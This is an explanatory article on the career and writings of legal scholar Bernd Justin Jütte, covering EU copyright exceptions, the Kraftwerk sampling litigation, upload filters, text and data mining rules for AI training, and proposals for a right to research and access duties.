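# Bernd Justin Jütte: his career and his work on EU copyright law and AI training

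## His education, academic posts and field of law

Bernd Justin Jütte is a German-trained legal scholar who teaches intellectual property law at University College Dublin (UCD). He specialises in European copyright law, particularly the exceptions that let people use a protected work without the copyright owner's permission. Since 2024 he has also written about using protected works to train artificial intelligence.

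AI training is closely related to Jütte's earlier work. Anyone who trains a model on a collection of articles has to copy them first, and under European law copying needs either the rightholder's permission or an exception. Jütte had worked on European copyright in the digital market since 2012. The book based on his doctorate, *Reconstructing European Copyright Law for the Digital Single Market* (2017), has a section on copy-reliant technologies, which are services such as search engines that copy works in bulk without anyone reading the copies. In 2022 he co-wrote an article in *Science* with seventeen others on reforming the law of text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of digital text and data to find patterns, trends and correlations. The legal argument about AI training is largely about the same rules.

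### Degrees and posts

Jütte took an LLB at the University of Greifswald in Germany and then a master's degree in European law (Master en Droit Européen) at the University of Luxembourg. The Copyright Society's undated profile, *Dr. Bernd Justin Jütte*, lists both degrees without years. In the acknowledgements to his book, Jütte credits Professor Stefan Braum with encouraging him to come to Luxembourg in 2009, so he may have begun the master's that year.

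He stayed for a doctorate, which the Luxembourg National Research Fund paid for from March 2012 to the end of February 2016. He defended his thesis, *European Copyright Management in Need of Reconstruction*, on 16 February 2016. Mark D. Cole, a professor of media and telecommunication law, supervised it. One of the examiners was Christophe Geiger, an intellectual property scholar who now teaches at Luiss Guido Carli University in Rome and has since become Jütte's regular co-author.

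Nomos and Hart published the thesis in 2017 under its new title, as a book of about 630 pages on how the EU might rebuild its copyright rules for digital uses. *Glowing reviews for doctoral thesis in law* (2018), a University of Luxembourg news item, quotes two reviews. Thomas Hoeren, a German law professor, wrote that the thesis "deserves great respect and deep admiration", and Paul Torremans called it essential reading in the *Common Market Law Review*. Torremans was a professor at the University of Nottingham, where Jütte was also working by then, so the praise came from a colleague.

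After finishing his doctorate, Jütte went to the University of Nottingham as a post-doctoral researcher, the University of Luxembourg reported in December 2018. He signed the acknowledgements in his book from Nottingham in March 2017. By November 2019 he was an Assistant Professor, according to the University of Nottingham's *Nottingham academics make recommendations to protect the rights of copyright users online* (2019), which also names him as a co-drafter of recommendations on what users may do with protected works on online platforms. He wrote them with academics from Amsterdam, Strasbourg and Tilburg, and more than 40 scholars signed them. Neither university gives the date he started at Nottingham or the date he changed rank.

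In August 2020 Jütte joined University College Dublin's Sutherland School of Law as an Assistant Professor in Intellectual Property Law. He is now an Associate Professor, and was probably promoted between September 2024 and April 2026. The author note to Geiger and Jütte's article *Copyright as an Access Right*, published online on 23 September 2024, still lists him as Assistant Professor, while the list of contributors in their *Enabling Access, Fostering Innovation* (2026) gives the higher rank. The Copyright Society also calls him Associate Professor on a page advertising its 2025 meeting in Dublin, which suggests he was promoted by 2025, though the page may have been updated later. An undated university staff list also gives his rank as Associate Professor, but does not narrow the range.

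His present duties are less certain, because two undated profiles disagree. According to the Copyright Society, he directs the MSc in International Law & Business and teaches copyright and European law. On digitalpolicy.ie he is an Assistant Professor who directs the LLM in Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law, teaches copyright and patent law, and serves as Vice Principal for Globalisation in UCD's College of Social Sciences and Law. The lower rank, and a list of recent publications that stops at 2022, suggest that the digitalpolicy.ie profile is older, which would make the MSc his current programme. But the Copyright Society's profile seems partly out of date, since it lists his new rank in Dublin alongside a research title in Lithuania that he no longer held by September 2024. The MSc role may therefore be out of date too. University College Dublin's *College Leadership*,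 also undated, names Laura Taylor as Vice-Principal for Global Engagement. If that is the globalisation post under a new name, Jütte no longer holds it.

The Lithuanian post is at Vytautas Magnus University in Kaunas. Jütte thanked his students in Kaunas in the 2017 book, so he was teaching there by March of that year. The Copyright Society lists his subjects at the university as Internet law and intellectual property law. Both undated profiles list him as a Senior Researcher there, while the 2024 article and the 2026 book give his title as Chief Researcher at the university's Vytautas Kavolis institute, a centre for transdisciplinary research. The university's staff record, *Jütte, Bernd Justin*, lists him as an employee and has a department entry dated 1 September 2023, but the department's name is missing. The date could mark his move to the institute, but nothing in the record confirms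 it.

He has also continued to teach at the University of Luxembourg, where the Copyright Society lists his courses as Intellectual Property Law and Internet Litigation. He was a visiting professor at Luiss, Geiger's university, in 2024, and has also taught in Portugal and Cyprus. While at UCD, he won a Charlemont Grant from the Royal Irish Academy for work on copyright in online teaching, according to University College Dublin's *Dr. Bernd Justin Jütte wins RIA Charlemont Grant*.

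### Blogging and editing

Much of Jütte's writing for practitioners appears on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, which Kluwer Law International runs for lawyers working in Europe. His author page, Wolters Kluwer's *Bernd Justin Jütte*, listed 29 posts by mid-2026. Several deal with German cases, including a February 2025 ruling in which the Federal Court of Justice refused copyright protection to two sandal designs. His posts on AI include one on OpenAI's May 2024 statement about training data and one on a report that the European Parliament adopted in March 2026. He is not among the four managing editors and one associate editor listed on Kluwer Copyright Blog's *About Us*.

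Jütte and Geiger edited the 2026 book, a collection of twelve chapters on access to knowledge. Verfassungsblog, a Berlin-based publisher of writing on constitutional law, released it in April of that year. The book followed a conference at the European Parliament in Strasbourg in July 2025. Jütte wrote one chapter alone and another with Geiger.

### The copyright rules behind his work

Copyright gives its owner exclusive rights, so others need the owner's permission to do certain things with the work. In the EU, a text, picture or piece of music qualifies if it is its author's own intellectual creation, and protection lasts until 70 years after the author's death. The law protects expression, not the facts or ideas expressed. In a 2025 post for Verfassungsblog, *Rooting Access in the Union's Constitutional Norms and Values*, Jütte compares expression to packaging. Copyright covers the package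 and leaves the knowledge inside free, but knowledge can only be shared in packages, so whoever controls the package controls access to the knowledge. A developer who wants only the statistical patterns in a million news articles is in the same position, because copyright doesn't protect the patterns but does protect the articles that contain them.

Each of the 27 EU member states has its own copyright statute, and EU directives set out what those statutes must contain. A regulation, such as the AI Act, applies directly and needs no national statute. When a national court is unsure what a directive means, it can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose answer binds courts across the Union. The CJEU interprets directives in light of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects intellectual property as a form of property, as well as freedom of expression, information,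 the arts and science. Much of Jütte's work concerns what should happen when those rights conflict.

The central text is the EU's 2001 copyright directive, usually called the InfoSoc Directive. It harmonised the main exclusive rights, including the right of communication to the public, which covers putting a work online, and the right of reproduction. The right of reproduction covers copies of every kind, direct or indirect, temporary or permanent, whole or partial, so almost anything a computer does with a work counts as copying, including steps that nobody would notice.

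Article 5 of the same directive lists the twenty-one permitted exceptions. Only one was compulsory for the member states in 2001, an exception for transient copies such as those made by a browser or a network. Each state could choose from the other twenty, which included exceptions for quotation, parody, private copying, teaching and non-commercial research. The list is closed, or "exhaustive", as a heading in Jütte's 2017 book puts it, so a national parliament may not add new exceptions. Even a listed exception has to pass the three-step test. It must apply only in certain special cases, not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and not unreasonably prejudice the rightholder's legitimate interests.

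The American fair use doctrine is an open standard. A judge weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market, and can apply these factors to technologies that legislators did not foresee. In Europe, by contrast, a new kind of use must fit an existing exception or be permitted by new legislation. Developers who store training data for months would struggle to argue that their copies are transient, and commercial developers cannot rely on an exception for non-commercial research.

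The 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market (CDSM Directive) added two exceptions for text and data mining (TDM) that every member state must adopt. Article 3 lets research organisations, such as universities, and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums, copy works to mine them for scientific research. They may keep the copies, stored securely, for purposes such as checking results. Rightholders cannot refuse, and contract terms that forbid the mining are unenforceable.

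The exception in Article 4 is open to anyone, including companies, for any purpose, but rightholders can opt out. Under Article 4(3), they do so by expressly reserving the use "in an appropriate manner", which for material on the public internet means something like a machine-readable notice. A company then needs a licence to mine the work. If the rightholder has not opted out, the company may go ahead, and the directive provides for no payment.

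Both articles also apply only to works the user can lawfully access, for example through a subscription or because they are freely available online. Tatiana-Eleni Synodinou and Giorgos Vrakas call this requirement a gatekeeper in the title of their chapter in Geiger and Jütte's 2026 collection.

Article 17 of the CDSM Directive governs the liability of platforms that host what their users upload. When such a platform gives the public access to a protected work, the law treats the platform as communicating it, so the platform needs permission. A platform without permission escapes liability only if it has made best efforts to get permission and to keep out works that rightholders have identified, and has acted quickly on notices, including by trying to stop the same work from being uploaded again. In practice, a large video site needs software that scans uploads to do this. However, Article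 17(7) states that these efforts must not block lawful uploads, and it guarantees users the exceptions for quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche. The recommendations that Jütte co-drafted at Nottingham covered how to implement Article 17 without blocking what users are entitled to post.

The newest rule is in the AI Act of 2024. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, the policy must cover identifying and respecting opt-outs under Article 4(3) of the 2019 directive, using state-of-the-art technology where necessary. The duty has applied since August 2025. It does not create a new exclusive right or exception, so copyright law still determines whether a particular act of copying infringes. But it does show that the legislature expected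 Article 4 to matter for AI training, which the text of the directive does not mention. According to a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the Act, a provider selling a model in the EU should meet the duty wherever the training took place. This is in tension with the territorial nature of copyright, under which American law ordinarily governs a copy made in California.

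## Copyright reform, sampling and upload filters

Before he turned to AI training, Jütte wrote mostly about how far people may reuse protected works without permission. EU law has a closed list of exceptions, and a musician or teacher whose use is not on it can only argue that a fundamental right, such as artistic freedom, protects that use. Jütte's doctoral thesis treated the narrowness of the list as a problem for the legislature. A German lawsuit over two seconds of music then brought the issue before the courts, and he has co-written at least five pieces about the case since 2017.

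### The 2017 book

*Reconstructing European Copyright Law for the Digital Single Market* appeared while the EU was negotiating what became the CDSM Directive. According to his publisher's summary, Jütte argues that neither the EU's directives and regulations nor the reform proposals of the time contained the fundamental principles that a systematic European copyright law would need. He examines four areas: the territorial limits of copyright, including whether someone who buys a digital file may resell it; exceptions; technological protection measures, or digital locks; and collective management, in which one organisation licenses the works of many rightholders.

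In the part on exceptions, Jütte considers ways to adapt the list to digital uses. The legislature could add new exceptions, though he warns in one heading of "a dangerous precedent" and in another of continuing inflexibility. Courts could read the existing exceptions more widely or make more use of the three-step test. The EU could import American fair use, though he asks whether it is "really that flexible", or write its own general clause, an open norm. He develops this last idea at some length, covering where the clause should go, how fundamental rights and new technology should shape it, and how to meet rightholders' concerns. He calls the balance he wants between rightholders and users "Guided Flexibility", which should be flexible and fair but tied to principles.

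He then compares three ways to legislate. The EU could update the InfoSoc Directive, write a European Copyright Code that applies directly in every member state, or create a unitary copyright, a single EU-wide right that would replace the national ones or exist beside them. He calls the unitary right "elegant", with the quotation marks, but says in another heading that urgent problems need quick responses, which would favour the update. The 2019 CDSM Directive came closest to the update, adding exceptions to the list without an open norm.

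### Two seconds of Kraftwerk

The German electronic band Kraftwerk released "Metall auf Metall" in 1977. Twenty years later, the producers of Sabrina Setlur's song "Nur mir" copied about two seconds of its rhythm without asking and looped them under the new track. Kraftwerk sued the hip-hop producer Moses Pelham and others, relying mainly on the right of a phonogram producer. This right belongs to the person who made a sound recording, whether or not the recording is original, and doesn't cover the composition on it.

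The Hamburg Regional Court found for the band in 2004. In 2012 the Federal Court of Justice held that even the smallest sample infringes the right. German law then had a "free use" defence, section 24 of the Copyright Act, for people who made an independent work out of someone else's. But the court allowed samplers to use the defence only if they could not have recorded the sound themselves. Pelham brought a constitutional complaint, and in 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that this reading gave too little weight to artistic freedom under the German constitution.

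Jütte and Maier (2017) discussed the case at this stage in *A human right to sample*, asking in their subtitle whether the CJEU would "dance to the BGH-beat" (BGH is the German abbreviation for the Federal Court of Justice). A right to sample based on the German constitution was of limited use to Pelham. As Jütte and Priora (2020) explain in *The end of a legal franchise*, German fundamental rights applied only to acts before 22 December 2002, the deadline for putting the InfoSoc Directive into national law. Where the EU has fully harmonised the rules, the Charter applies instead. For every later copy of "Nur mir", Pelham therefore needed the CJEU to find similar room for artistic freedom in EU law.

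In July 2019, the CJEU largely ruled against Pelham. It held that copying any part of a recording, however short, infringes the producer's right unless the sampler changes the sample so that listeners can no longer recognise it in the new song. Pelham had also argued that national courts could allow creative uses on the basis of fundamental rights alone when no exception applied. The CJEU rejected this argument because such a rule would be close to an open norm, which would create legal uncertainty and undermine the harmonised list of exceptions. For the same reason, Germany could not keep its free use defence in its old form.

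The CJEU gave the same answer that day in two cases about press freedom, *Funke Medien* and *Spiegel Online*. Fundamental rights do not create exceptions outside the list, but courts must take them into account when interpreting the listed exceptions and when deciding how far an exclusive right reaches. The CJEU allowed unrecognisable samples after weighing artistic freedom against the producer's property right. In *The Pelham Chronicles* (2021), Jütte and Quintais read the three judgments together. They thought the German court's reference was especially important because its fairly technical question about copying sound recordings also raised the role of fundamental rights, in particular how far the right to quote extends to music.

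In April 2020 the Federal Court of Justice applied the CJEU's answer. It found that an average music listener would still recognise the sample, so the copying after 2002 was lawful only if an exception applied. The court found that none did. The sample was too prominent to count as incidental. "Nur mir" was not a parody, because it did not mock anything, and Germany had never enacted an exception for pastiche. The sample was not a quotation either, because a listener would not notice that the loop came from another work, so there could be no interaction between the two songs.

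Jütte and Priora were not surprised by the result, but they thought that "the room for musical creativity has shrunk significantly". A recording now had stronger protection against copying than the composition on it. They approved of the average listener standard because it protects the producer against copies that might replace the original in the market. They disliked the test for quotation, which required a listener to recognise the sample as borrowed without the original to compare it with. They praised the court's "act of rebellion" in keeping the old free use provision as a shell for exceptions that EU law allows, and they hoped this might one day bring back some flexibility. The German legislature abolished the provision the following year.

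### The second reference and pastiche

The new provision helped Pelham more than the old one could have. Article 17(7) of the CDSM Directive obliged member states to protect pastiche on upload platforms, and Germany went further by also allowing it elsewhere from 7 June 2021. The government's explanatory memorandum mentioned remixes, memes, fan fiction and sampling. In April 2022 the Hamburg Higher Regional Court held that "Nur mir" was a lawful pastiche, and on appeal the Federal Court of Justice asked the CJEU what "pastiche" means.

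While that reference was pending, Mezei, Jütte and colleagues (2024), in *Oops, I Sampled Again*, looked for an existing definition of pastiche and found none, in national copyright laws or elsewhere. They counted at least eight historical meanings, some of them contradictory, from artificial stone in the sixteenth century to operas put together from other operas in the eighteenth. They therefore proposed their own definition, which they also set out in a Wolters Kluwer blog post, *Oops, I sampled again*. They argued that pastiche should cover the use of protected parts of a work, because imitating a style needs no exception. The new work would not have to be humorous, pay homage or be original, but its source would have to stay recognisable. Under this approach, which they called "pastiche with", an artist could use an existing work for a variety of expressive purposes. They accepted that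 the exception could not become a catch-all, and relied on the three-step test to protect rightholders in particular cases.

The CJEU answered on 14 April 2026. Its press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for ‘pastiche’* (2026), defines a pastiche as a creation that evokes an existing work, differs noticeably from it, and uses some of its characteristic protected elements to engage with it in a recognisable "artistic or creative dialogue". The dialogue may be an open imitation of style, a tribute, or humorous or critical engagement, but concealed imitation does not qualify. Nobody has to prove what the artist intended, as long as a person who knows the original can recognise the pastiche.

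Most of this agrees with what Jütte and his co-authors proposed: protected elements are included, humour is optional, and the exception is not a catch-all. The requirement of a dialogue looks narrower than "pastiche with", since the new work has to engage with the old one and not merely use it to say something else. How much narrower depends on what courts count as a dialogue, and in Pelham's case they required quite little. The Hamburg court had found that "Nur mir" engages artistically with the rhythm by moving it into another genre at a slower tempo, while leaving it recognisable. On 3 September 2026 the Federal Court of Justice upheld that decision. As Klassen-Rock (2026) reports in *Metall auf Metall*, the Federal Court found that the sample interferes with Kraftwerk's rights but is lawful as pastiche.

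Six years earlier, the same court had found no interaction between the same two songs. Since then, Germany had introduced a pastiche exception, and the CJEU had judged recognition from the perspective of someone who already knows the original. The quotation test that Jütte and Priora criticised in 2020 did not assume that the listener knew the original.

According to Schwarzkopp (2026), in *BGH entscheidet pro Moses Pelham im Rechtsstreit mit Kraftwerk*, Ralf Hütter, co-founder of the losing side, Kraftwerk, said that the courts had still not explained when borrowing becomes a creative dialogue and when it is illegal sampling. The German music industry association asked which commercial samples will need a licence if a change of genre and musical setting is enough. The concern is reasonable, because most samples in pop music end up in a different setting, and a listener who knows the source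 can often recognise them. Pelham's lawyer answers that secret borrowing remains unlawful, but this does not settle when a recognisable commercial sample needs a licence.

The case is not quite over. Pelham's copying was lawful until December 2002 under the old German rules, and again from June 2021 as pastiche. The German courts found an infringement for the years in between. Pelham's law firm, Schalast, says the Federal Constitutional Court has agreed to rule on a complaint against that finding. Preiss (2026) reported in September, in *Kraftwerk sample saga heads to next chapter after German copyright ruling*, that Kraftwerk might still receive damages for this period and that a decision was due before the end of the year.

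### Upload filters

Article 17 gave Germany a reason to adopt the pastiche exception, and it also gives large platforms a reason to scan what their users upload. The software usually compares a digital fingerprint of each file with fingerprints of works supplied by rightholders. It can detect two seconds of "Metall auf Metall" in a new song, but not whether the song is in an artistic dialogue with Kraftwerk. German judges took years to decide that question, even with both recordings and expert lawyers before them. Quotation and parody raise the same difficulty, because a lawful and an unlawful upload may contain identical copied material and differ in what the uploader does with it.

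Geiger and Jütte made this argument in a 2021 *GRUR International* article whose title calls platform liability under Article 17, automated filtering and fundamental rights "an impossible match". They expected that platforms would have little choice but to filter uploads, and that the filters would block lawful speech and art along with infringements. They also saw a conflict with the ban on general monitoring, since software that looks for particular works still has to check every upload. Platforms also have an incentive to block too much, because one that lets an infringing video through may be liable for it, while one that blocks a lawful parody usually faces only a complaint from the user.

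Poland had already asked the CJEU in 2019 to annul the parts of Article 17 that lead to filtering, arguing that they violate freedom of expression. The CJEU dismissed the challenge on 26 April 2022. It accepted that the largest platforms cannot meet their duties without automated tools, and that checking uploads in advance restricts users' freedom of expression. But it considered the restriction justified because the legislation included safeguards. Platforms may not use filters that fail to distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content. They do not have to block an upload if they would need to make their own legal assessment to know that it infringes. Rightholders must first supply the relevant information, and users must be able to complain and have wrongly blocked material restored. Jütte and Giulia Priora commented on the judgment in an article for the *European Intellectual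 Property Review*, according to digitalpolicy.ie.

The CJEU agreed with the critics about what a filter must be able to do, but still upheld the law. If Geiger and Jütte are right that software cannot recognise when a copyright exception applies, platforms may automatically block only obvious infringements, such as a complete film or an unaltered album track. A defender of Article 17 could reply that rightholders care most about these cases, so a filter limited to them would still be useful. The court did not specify how close a match must be before a platform can treat it as obvious, but a short sample in a new song should not be enough.

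### Copyright in online teaching

Teachers faced a similar problem when universities closed their buildings during the COVID-19 pandemic. Reading a passage aloud in a classroom rarely raises a copyright question, but posting it on a course website means copying it and communicating it to others.

Jütte's Charlemont Grant from the Royal Irish Academy, which he seems to have won in 2021, paid for CoDE, a project with researchers at the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies in Pisa. It set out to map the copyright exceptions that matter for online teaching, according to University College Dublin. It also planned an observatory to follow how member states implement Article 5 of the CDSM Directive. That article requires them to allow digital uses of works to illustrate teaching, on a school's or university's premises or on a secure network for its students and staff. However, a member state may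 exclude some uses or types of work from the exception if suitable licences are easily available, so a lecturer in one country may need a licence for something a colleague in another can do without one.

In 2022 Jütte, Priora and two others published *Zooming in on Education*, an empirical study of digital platforms and copyright in the United Kingdom, Italy and the Netherlands. Italy and the Netherlands had to adopt Article 5, while the United Kingdom had left the EU and kept its own teaching exceptions.

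## The right to research and copyright as an access right

Researchers often need articles that are behind a paywall, and a copyright exception that lets them make copies is of little use if they can't get access to them. Since 2022 Jütte and Christophe Geiger have argued that existing human rights together protect research, and that copyright law should make more room for it. In 2024 they went further and proposed that rightholders have a duty to provide access.

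Geiger wrote about both ideas before he and Jütte worked out the detailed legal argument together. He discussed a right to research in a working paper while he was still at the University of Strasbourg, and he published a chapter called "Copyright as an access right" in 2017.

### The argument for a right to research

The fullest version is an 86-page article by Geiger and Jütte (2023), *Conceptualizing a ‘Right to Research’ and its Implications for Copyright Law*, which had circulated as a working paper since July 2022. It starts from the premise that human rights law already protects research, although no relevant treaty names a right to research. In his 2025 essay for Verfassungsblog, Jütte describes the right as a composite of other rights. Freedom of expression, in Article 11 of the Charter, includes the freedom to receive information as well as to publish it. The International Covenant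 on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a UN treaty, adds a right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. In their 2024 article, Geiger and Jütte also base their case for access on the freedom of the arts and sciences, the right to education and, to some extent, the freedom to conduct a business, since companies need information to innovate.

The second premise is that Article 3(3) of the Treaty on European Union commits the EU to promoting scientific and technological advance, so copyright law works against the treaty when it obstructs research.

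Geiger and Jütte then argue that EU copyright law obstructs research. They consider the recent exceptions for research and for TDM a small improvement. Each exception covers a particular use, and no general rule gives research priority across copyright law. Meanwhile, researchers increasingly need to copy and store large amounts of material.

They conclude that courts should interpret copyright law, and legislatures should reform it, in light of a right to research. Ideally, the EU would also add this right to the Charter as a precondition for protecting creators' interests. They base this on Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which first gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and then protects authors. The order of the two paragraphs is weak evidence that one right outranks the other, but their pairing shows that the drafters considered the rights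 together.

Article 13 of the Charter already states that scientific research "shall be free of constraint", but an express right to research would give judges a stronger right to weigh against copyright. Eurac Research, an Italian research centre, reports that some lawyers think Article 13 plays little part in legal practice because the EU has only modest powers over science. Jonathan Renaux, a constitutional lawyer who contributed to Geiger and Jütte's 2026 book, calls the present protection of access to knowledge fragmented and indirect. He notes that the European Court of Human Rights gives academics strong protection mainly when they act as public watchdogs. However, the Charter has the same legal rank as the EU treaties, and changing it would require every member state to agree. For the foreseeable future, the right to research is therefore mostly an argument about how to interpret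 existing law and what ordinary legislation to pass.

Article 3 of the CDSM Directive allows a university researcher to mine a publisher's paywalled articles if the university subscribes to them. Without a subscription, the researcher has no lawful access. Some cases are less clear. ILP Lab's *Strengthening research TDM for the AI-era*, a policy paper on how Article 3 works in practice, draws on interviews with universities, libraries and publishers, who were unsure whether subscriptions, free online content or licensed digital collections count as lawful access. A judge who accepted a right to research would have a reason to decide such cases in the researcher's favour, but could not order a publisher to give access to someone without a subscription.

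That situation is common. Martin Senftleben, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, reports in the 2026 book that 80% of the 635 researchers who answered the question in a 2023 survey had faced significant barriers because they lacked a subscription. The true share could be lower, because people who have had trouble with paywalls may be more likely to answer such a survey.

### The 2022 article in *Science*

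Jütte's work on research exceptions covered machine analysis before most people had heard of generative AI. He took part in a project, coordinated by American University in Washington, on the right to research in international copyright law. The project led to "Legal reform to enhance global text and data mining research", a *Science* article he co-signed. It appeared in early December 2022, the same week OpenAI released ChatGPT.

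The article is a policy argument, which one of its signatories summarised in The Taper's *Friday Read* (2022), on a University of Virginia library blog. According to the summary, copyright treaties protect owners clearly and uniformly but are vague and weak about the rights of the public, including researchers. Rules on mining therefore differ between countries, which hampers research worldwide. A separate study on Infojustice sorted countries by whether their research exceptions allow academic mining. Most fell in a middle group, whose exceptions permit some copying but restrict it in other ways, such as limiting how researchers share the copies. A team may therefore be allowed to build a collection of texts but not to send it to partners in another country.

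The signatories wanted researchers to have clearer and more uniform rights to mine copyrighted works. They called on every country to review its law, and on international institutions to guide the process, so that researchers could collaborate across borders. A committee of the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, was then discussing exceptions for research. PIJIP (2022), the American University programme that organised the article, hoped to influence that discussion and similar ones in national parliaments.

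In a companion post, Flynn and Vyas collected examples of what mining can do. The Canadian company BlueDot spotted the outbreak in Wuhan by analysing 100,000 news reports a day in 65 languages. In 2003, researchers used text mining to identify thalidomide, a drug withdrawn decades earlier, as a possible treatment for chronic hepatitis. Literary scholars analysed more than 100,000 novels and found that the space given to female characters shrank from the nineteenth century to the early 1960s. Mining only open sources would miss many articles. In 2012 the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, found that only 62% of 2,930 articles with "malaria" in the title were open to mining.

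Another of their examples is close to the later dispute about AI. To train translation software for languages such as Zulu and Swahili, projects in South Africa and Kenya have to copy newspapers whose publishers may refuse permission. Flynn and Vyas treated this as ordinary TDM research. The copying is much the same when a company trains a chatbot, but one of the usual arguments for allowing it is weaker. *Two Senses of a Right to Research* (2022), in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, quotes the argument that TDM researchers do not pass on the original expression to the public and do "not harm markets" for protected works. The argument is easy to accept for BlueDot's outbreak warnings, but harder to accept for a system whose output may compete with the works it was trained on.

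Slaw's main point is that a right to do research differs from a right to access it. Most countries' copyright exceptions already support a right to do research to some extent, but a right to access it is harder to establish because it has no similar basis to build on. Geiger and Jütte took up the right of access in 2024.

### Duties for rightholders

Geiger and Jütte first published *Copyright as an Access Right* in June 2024 as a study for COMMUNIA, which campaigns for the public domain, and Knowledge Rights 21, a library programme. They state that the study reflects only their own views, though both organisations had an interest in its conclusion. They use "access right" to mean a right to obtain access to works, not to control it.

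Geiger and Jütte reason that an exception is of little use to someone who cannot get hold of the work. The law may let a teacher show a film extract in class, for example, but the teacher still needs access to the film. The CJEU has begun to describe exceptions as rights of users. Geiger and Jütte argue that if users have rights, rightholders must have corresponding duties, because copyright rests on a social contract in which society grants exclusive rights in return for access to works.

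In *Synallagmatic Copyright* (November 2025), Geiger and Jütte describe copyright as "synallagmatic", a contract-law term for an agreement in which each side takes on an obligation in return for the other's, as in a sale, where the seller owes the goods and the buyer owes the money. They find this idea in the origins of copyright. Britain's Statute of Anne of 1710 was an act "for the encouragement of learning", and the US Constitution allows exclusive rights in order to promote science. In their view, the EU now enforces only one side of the bargain. Rightholders can get injunctions and make platforms remove content, but users have no comparable remedy when a licence or digital lock prevents a lawful use.

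The central duty they propose is to give access on fair and reasonable terms to works that are essential for teaching or research. Libraries, universities and similar institutions could enforce this duty, as could individuals in some cases. They compare these terms to the fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms on which companies commonly promise to license patents that are essential to a technical standard. For the researcher without a subscription, the publisher would have to offer the university access at a reasonable price. Article 3 would then allow the mining.

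Other changes would support this duty. Exceptions that reflect fundamental rights would become compulsory in every member state, and no contract could override them. EU law now protects only a few exceptions in this way. Libraries would gain a right to lend e-books on economically reasonable terms. Publishers can currently refuse to license an e-book or offer it only as part of a large package. An independent EU copyright regulator would help ensure that the rules favour access.

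A publisher would probably object most to the rule on who decides what is essential. Competition law can require a company to license its rights only when others cannot enter a market without them. Geiger and Jütte reject this test and leave the decision to the teacher, researcher or institution that wants the work, with a presumption in favour of those who belong to an institution. This fits badly with their own analogy to a synallagmatic contract, in which neither side alone decides what the other owes. They suggest an institutional framework for negotiations to keep the burden on rightholders proportionate, but the 2025 post does not explain how a publisher could rebut the presumption or how to calculate a fair price. Disputes over patent licences show that it can take years of litigation to settle what is "fair and reasonable".

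### Jütte's essay and the 2026 book

Three days before the post on synallagmatic copyright, Jütte published his own essay on Verfassungsblog. Much of it is about how digital publishing has increased publishers' control. A library that bought a printed book paid once and kept it, while a library that subscribes must keep paying or lose access. Publishers also sell works in bundles. Even the author of a scientific book cannot share it after granting a publisher an exclusive licence.

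In his essay, Jütte proposes openness as the general rule, meaning that information should be freely accessible when its use promotes research or education. He accepts that textbook authors may reasonably earn money from their work, but he cites a CJEU ruling on football broadcasts to argue that copyright does not guarantee the highest possible profit. He also asks for flexibility, in the form of exceptions that can adapt to new research methods. This continues the argument of his 2017 book. His third principle, individual informational autonomy, is that people who produce knowledge should keep enough control over it to share it.

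Several countries already have a rule that serves this kind of autonomy. Since 2013, Germany has let researchers put accepted manuscripts of their publicly funded work online for non-commercial purposes twelve months after publication, and they cannot give up this right by contract. Giulia Dore, who describes these laws in the 2026 book, wants an EU-wide version with as few restrictions as possible. It would open up many articles without making publishers negotiate with each reader, but only if researchers used it.

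Jütte also supports a "fifth freedom", which the former Italian prime minister Enrico Letta proposed in 2024. It would add research, innovation and education to the free movement of goods, services, people and capital. Anyone restricting the movement of knowledge would then need a convincing reason. Renaux explains that a new treaty freedom would also bring the Charter into more cases, as happened in 2020 when the CJEU ruled against Hungary's restrictions on foreign universities. But free movement rules mainly bind governments, so they would do less about a private publisher's paywall.

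The two November posts were part of a Verfassungsblog debate that became the 2026 book. Geiger's research centre at Luiss and Volt Europa, a pan-European political party, had organised the Strasbourg conference that led to it. In the introduction, Geiger and Damian Boeselager, a member of the European Parliament, call for a single EU copyright law and a "Digital Knowledge Agenda" during the current parliamentary term. The contributors include staff of COMMUNIA and of the international library federation, but none are from a publishing house. The book is best read as a case for reform, and it raises publishers' objections mainly to answer them.

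### Property and the closed list

One of those objections rests on the Charter's protection of intellectual property. A publisher whose business is selling access could argue that a duty to sell it on terms set by others takes away much of that property. Geiger and Jütte reply that property has a social function, and that the legislature must respect the fundamental rights of users as well as rightholders. Their case is strongest where the publisher still receives a reasonable price, because a duty to supply works for very little would be harder to defend, particularly under the three-step test.

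The CJEU's 2019 judgments are a more serious obstacle for the right to research, because a researcher whose use is not on the closed list of exceptions cannot rely on that right instead. Geiger and Jütte can accept this, because they ask courts only to interpret existing rules in light of fundamental rights, which the CJEU allows, and look to the legislature for the rest. They also point out that the court has moved closer to their position. It interpreted exceptions strictly in *Infopaq* (2009), later required them to be effective, and recognised them as rights of users in *Spiegel Online*, one of the 2019 judgments.

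A right to quote a newspaper doesn't include a right to receive a copy of it. The closest current law comes to a duty to provide access is a rule that member states must help the beneficiaries of certain exceptions get past digital locks, which Geiger and Jütte say many states have not properly implemented. A general duty would need new legislation. Fundamental rights give the EU good reasons to pass it, but they don't clearly require it, since a legislature could also support research by paying for open access or by widening the exceptions.

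### Senftleben's general research exemption

Senftleben prefers wider exceptions, and in the 2026 book he proposes rewriting the optional research exception in the InfoSoc Directive, which member states have adopted in different forms or not at all. His version would be compulsory and would cover research of any kind, including partnerships with companies. No contract could override it, and researchers could break a digital lock if the rightholder failed to make the exception usable. He also relies on the right to research to argue that scientific use always counts as a "special case" under the three-step test. In *Towards a European Research Freedom Act*, Senftleben, Szkalej and colleagues suggest that the reform could be part of a broader EU law on research.

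Senftleben's proposal differs from Geiger and Jütte's mainly in how it treats researchers without a subscription. He would relax the lawful access requirement so that one partner's subscription could cover a whole cross-border project. If a university in Dublin had no access to a collection but its partner in Amsterdam did, both could use it. If neither had access, his exemption would not oblige the publisher to sell it to them, whereas Geiger and Jütte's access duty would. But his proposal would be easier to put into practice, because it needs no regulator, no pricing system and no decision about which works are essential.

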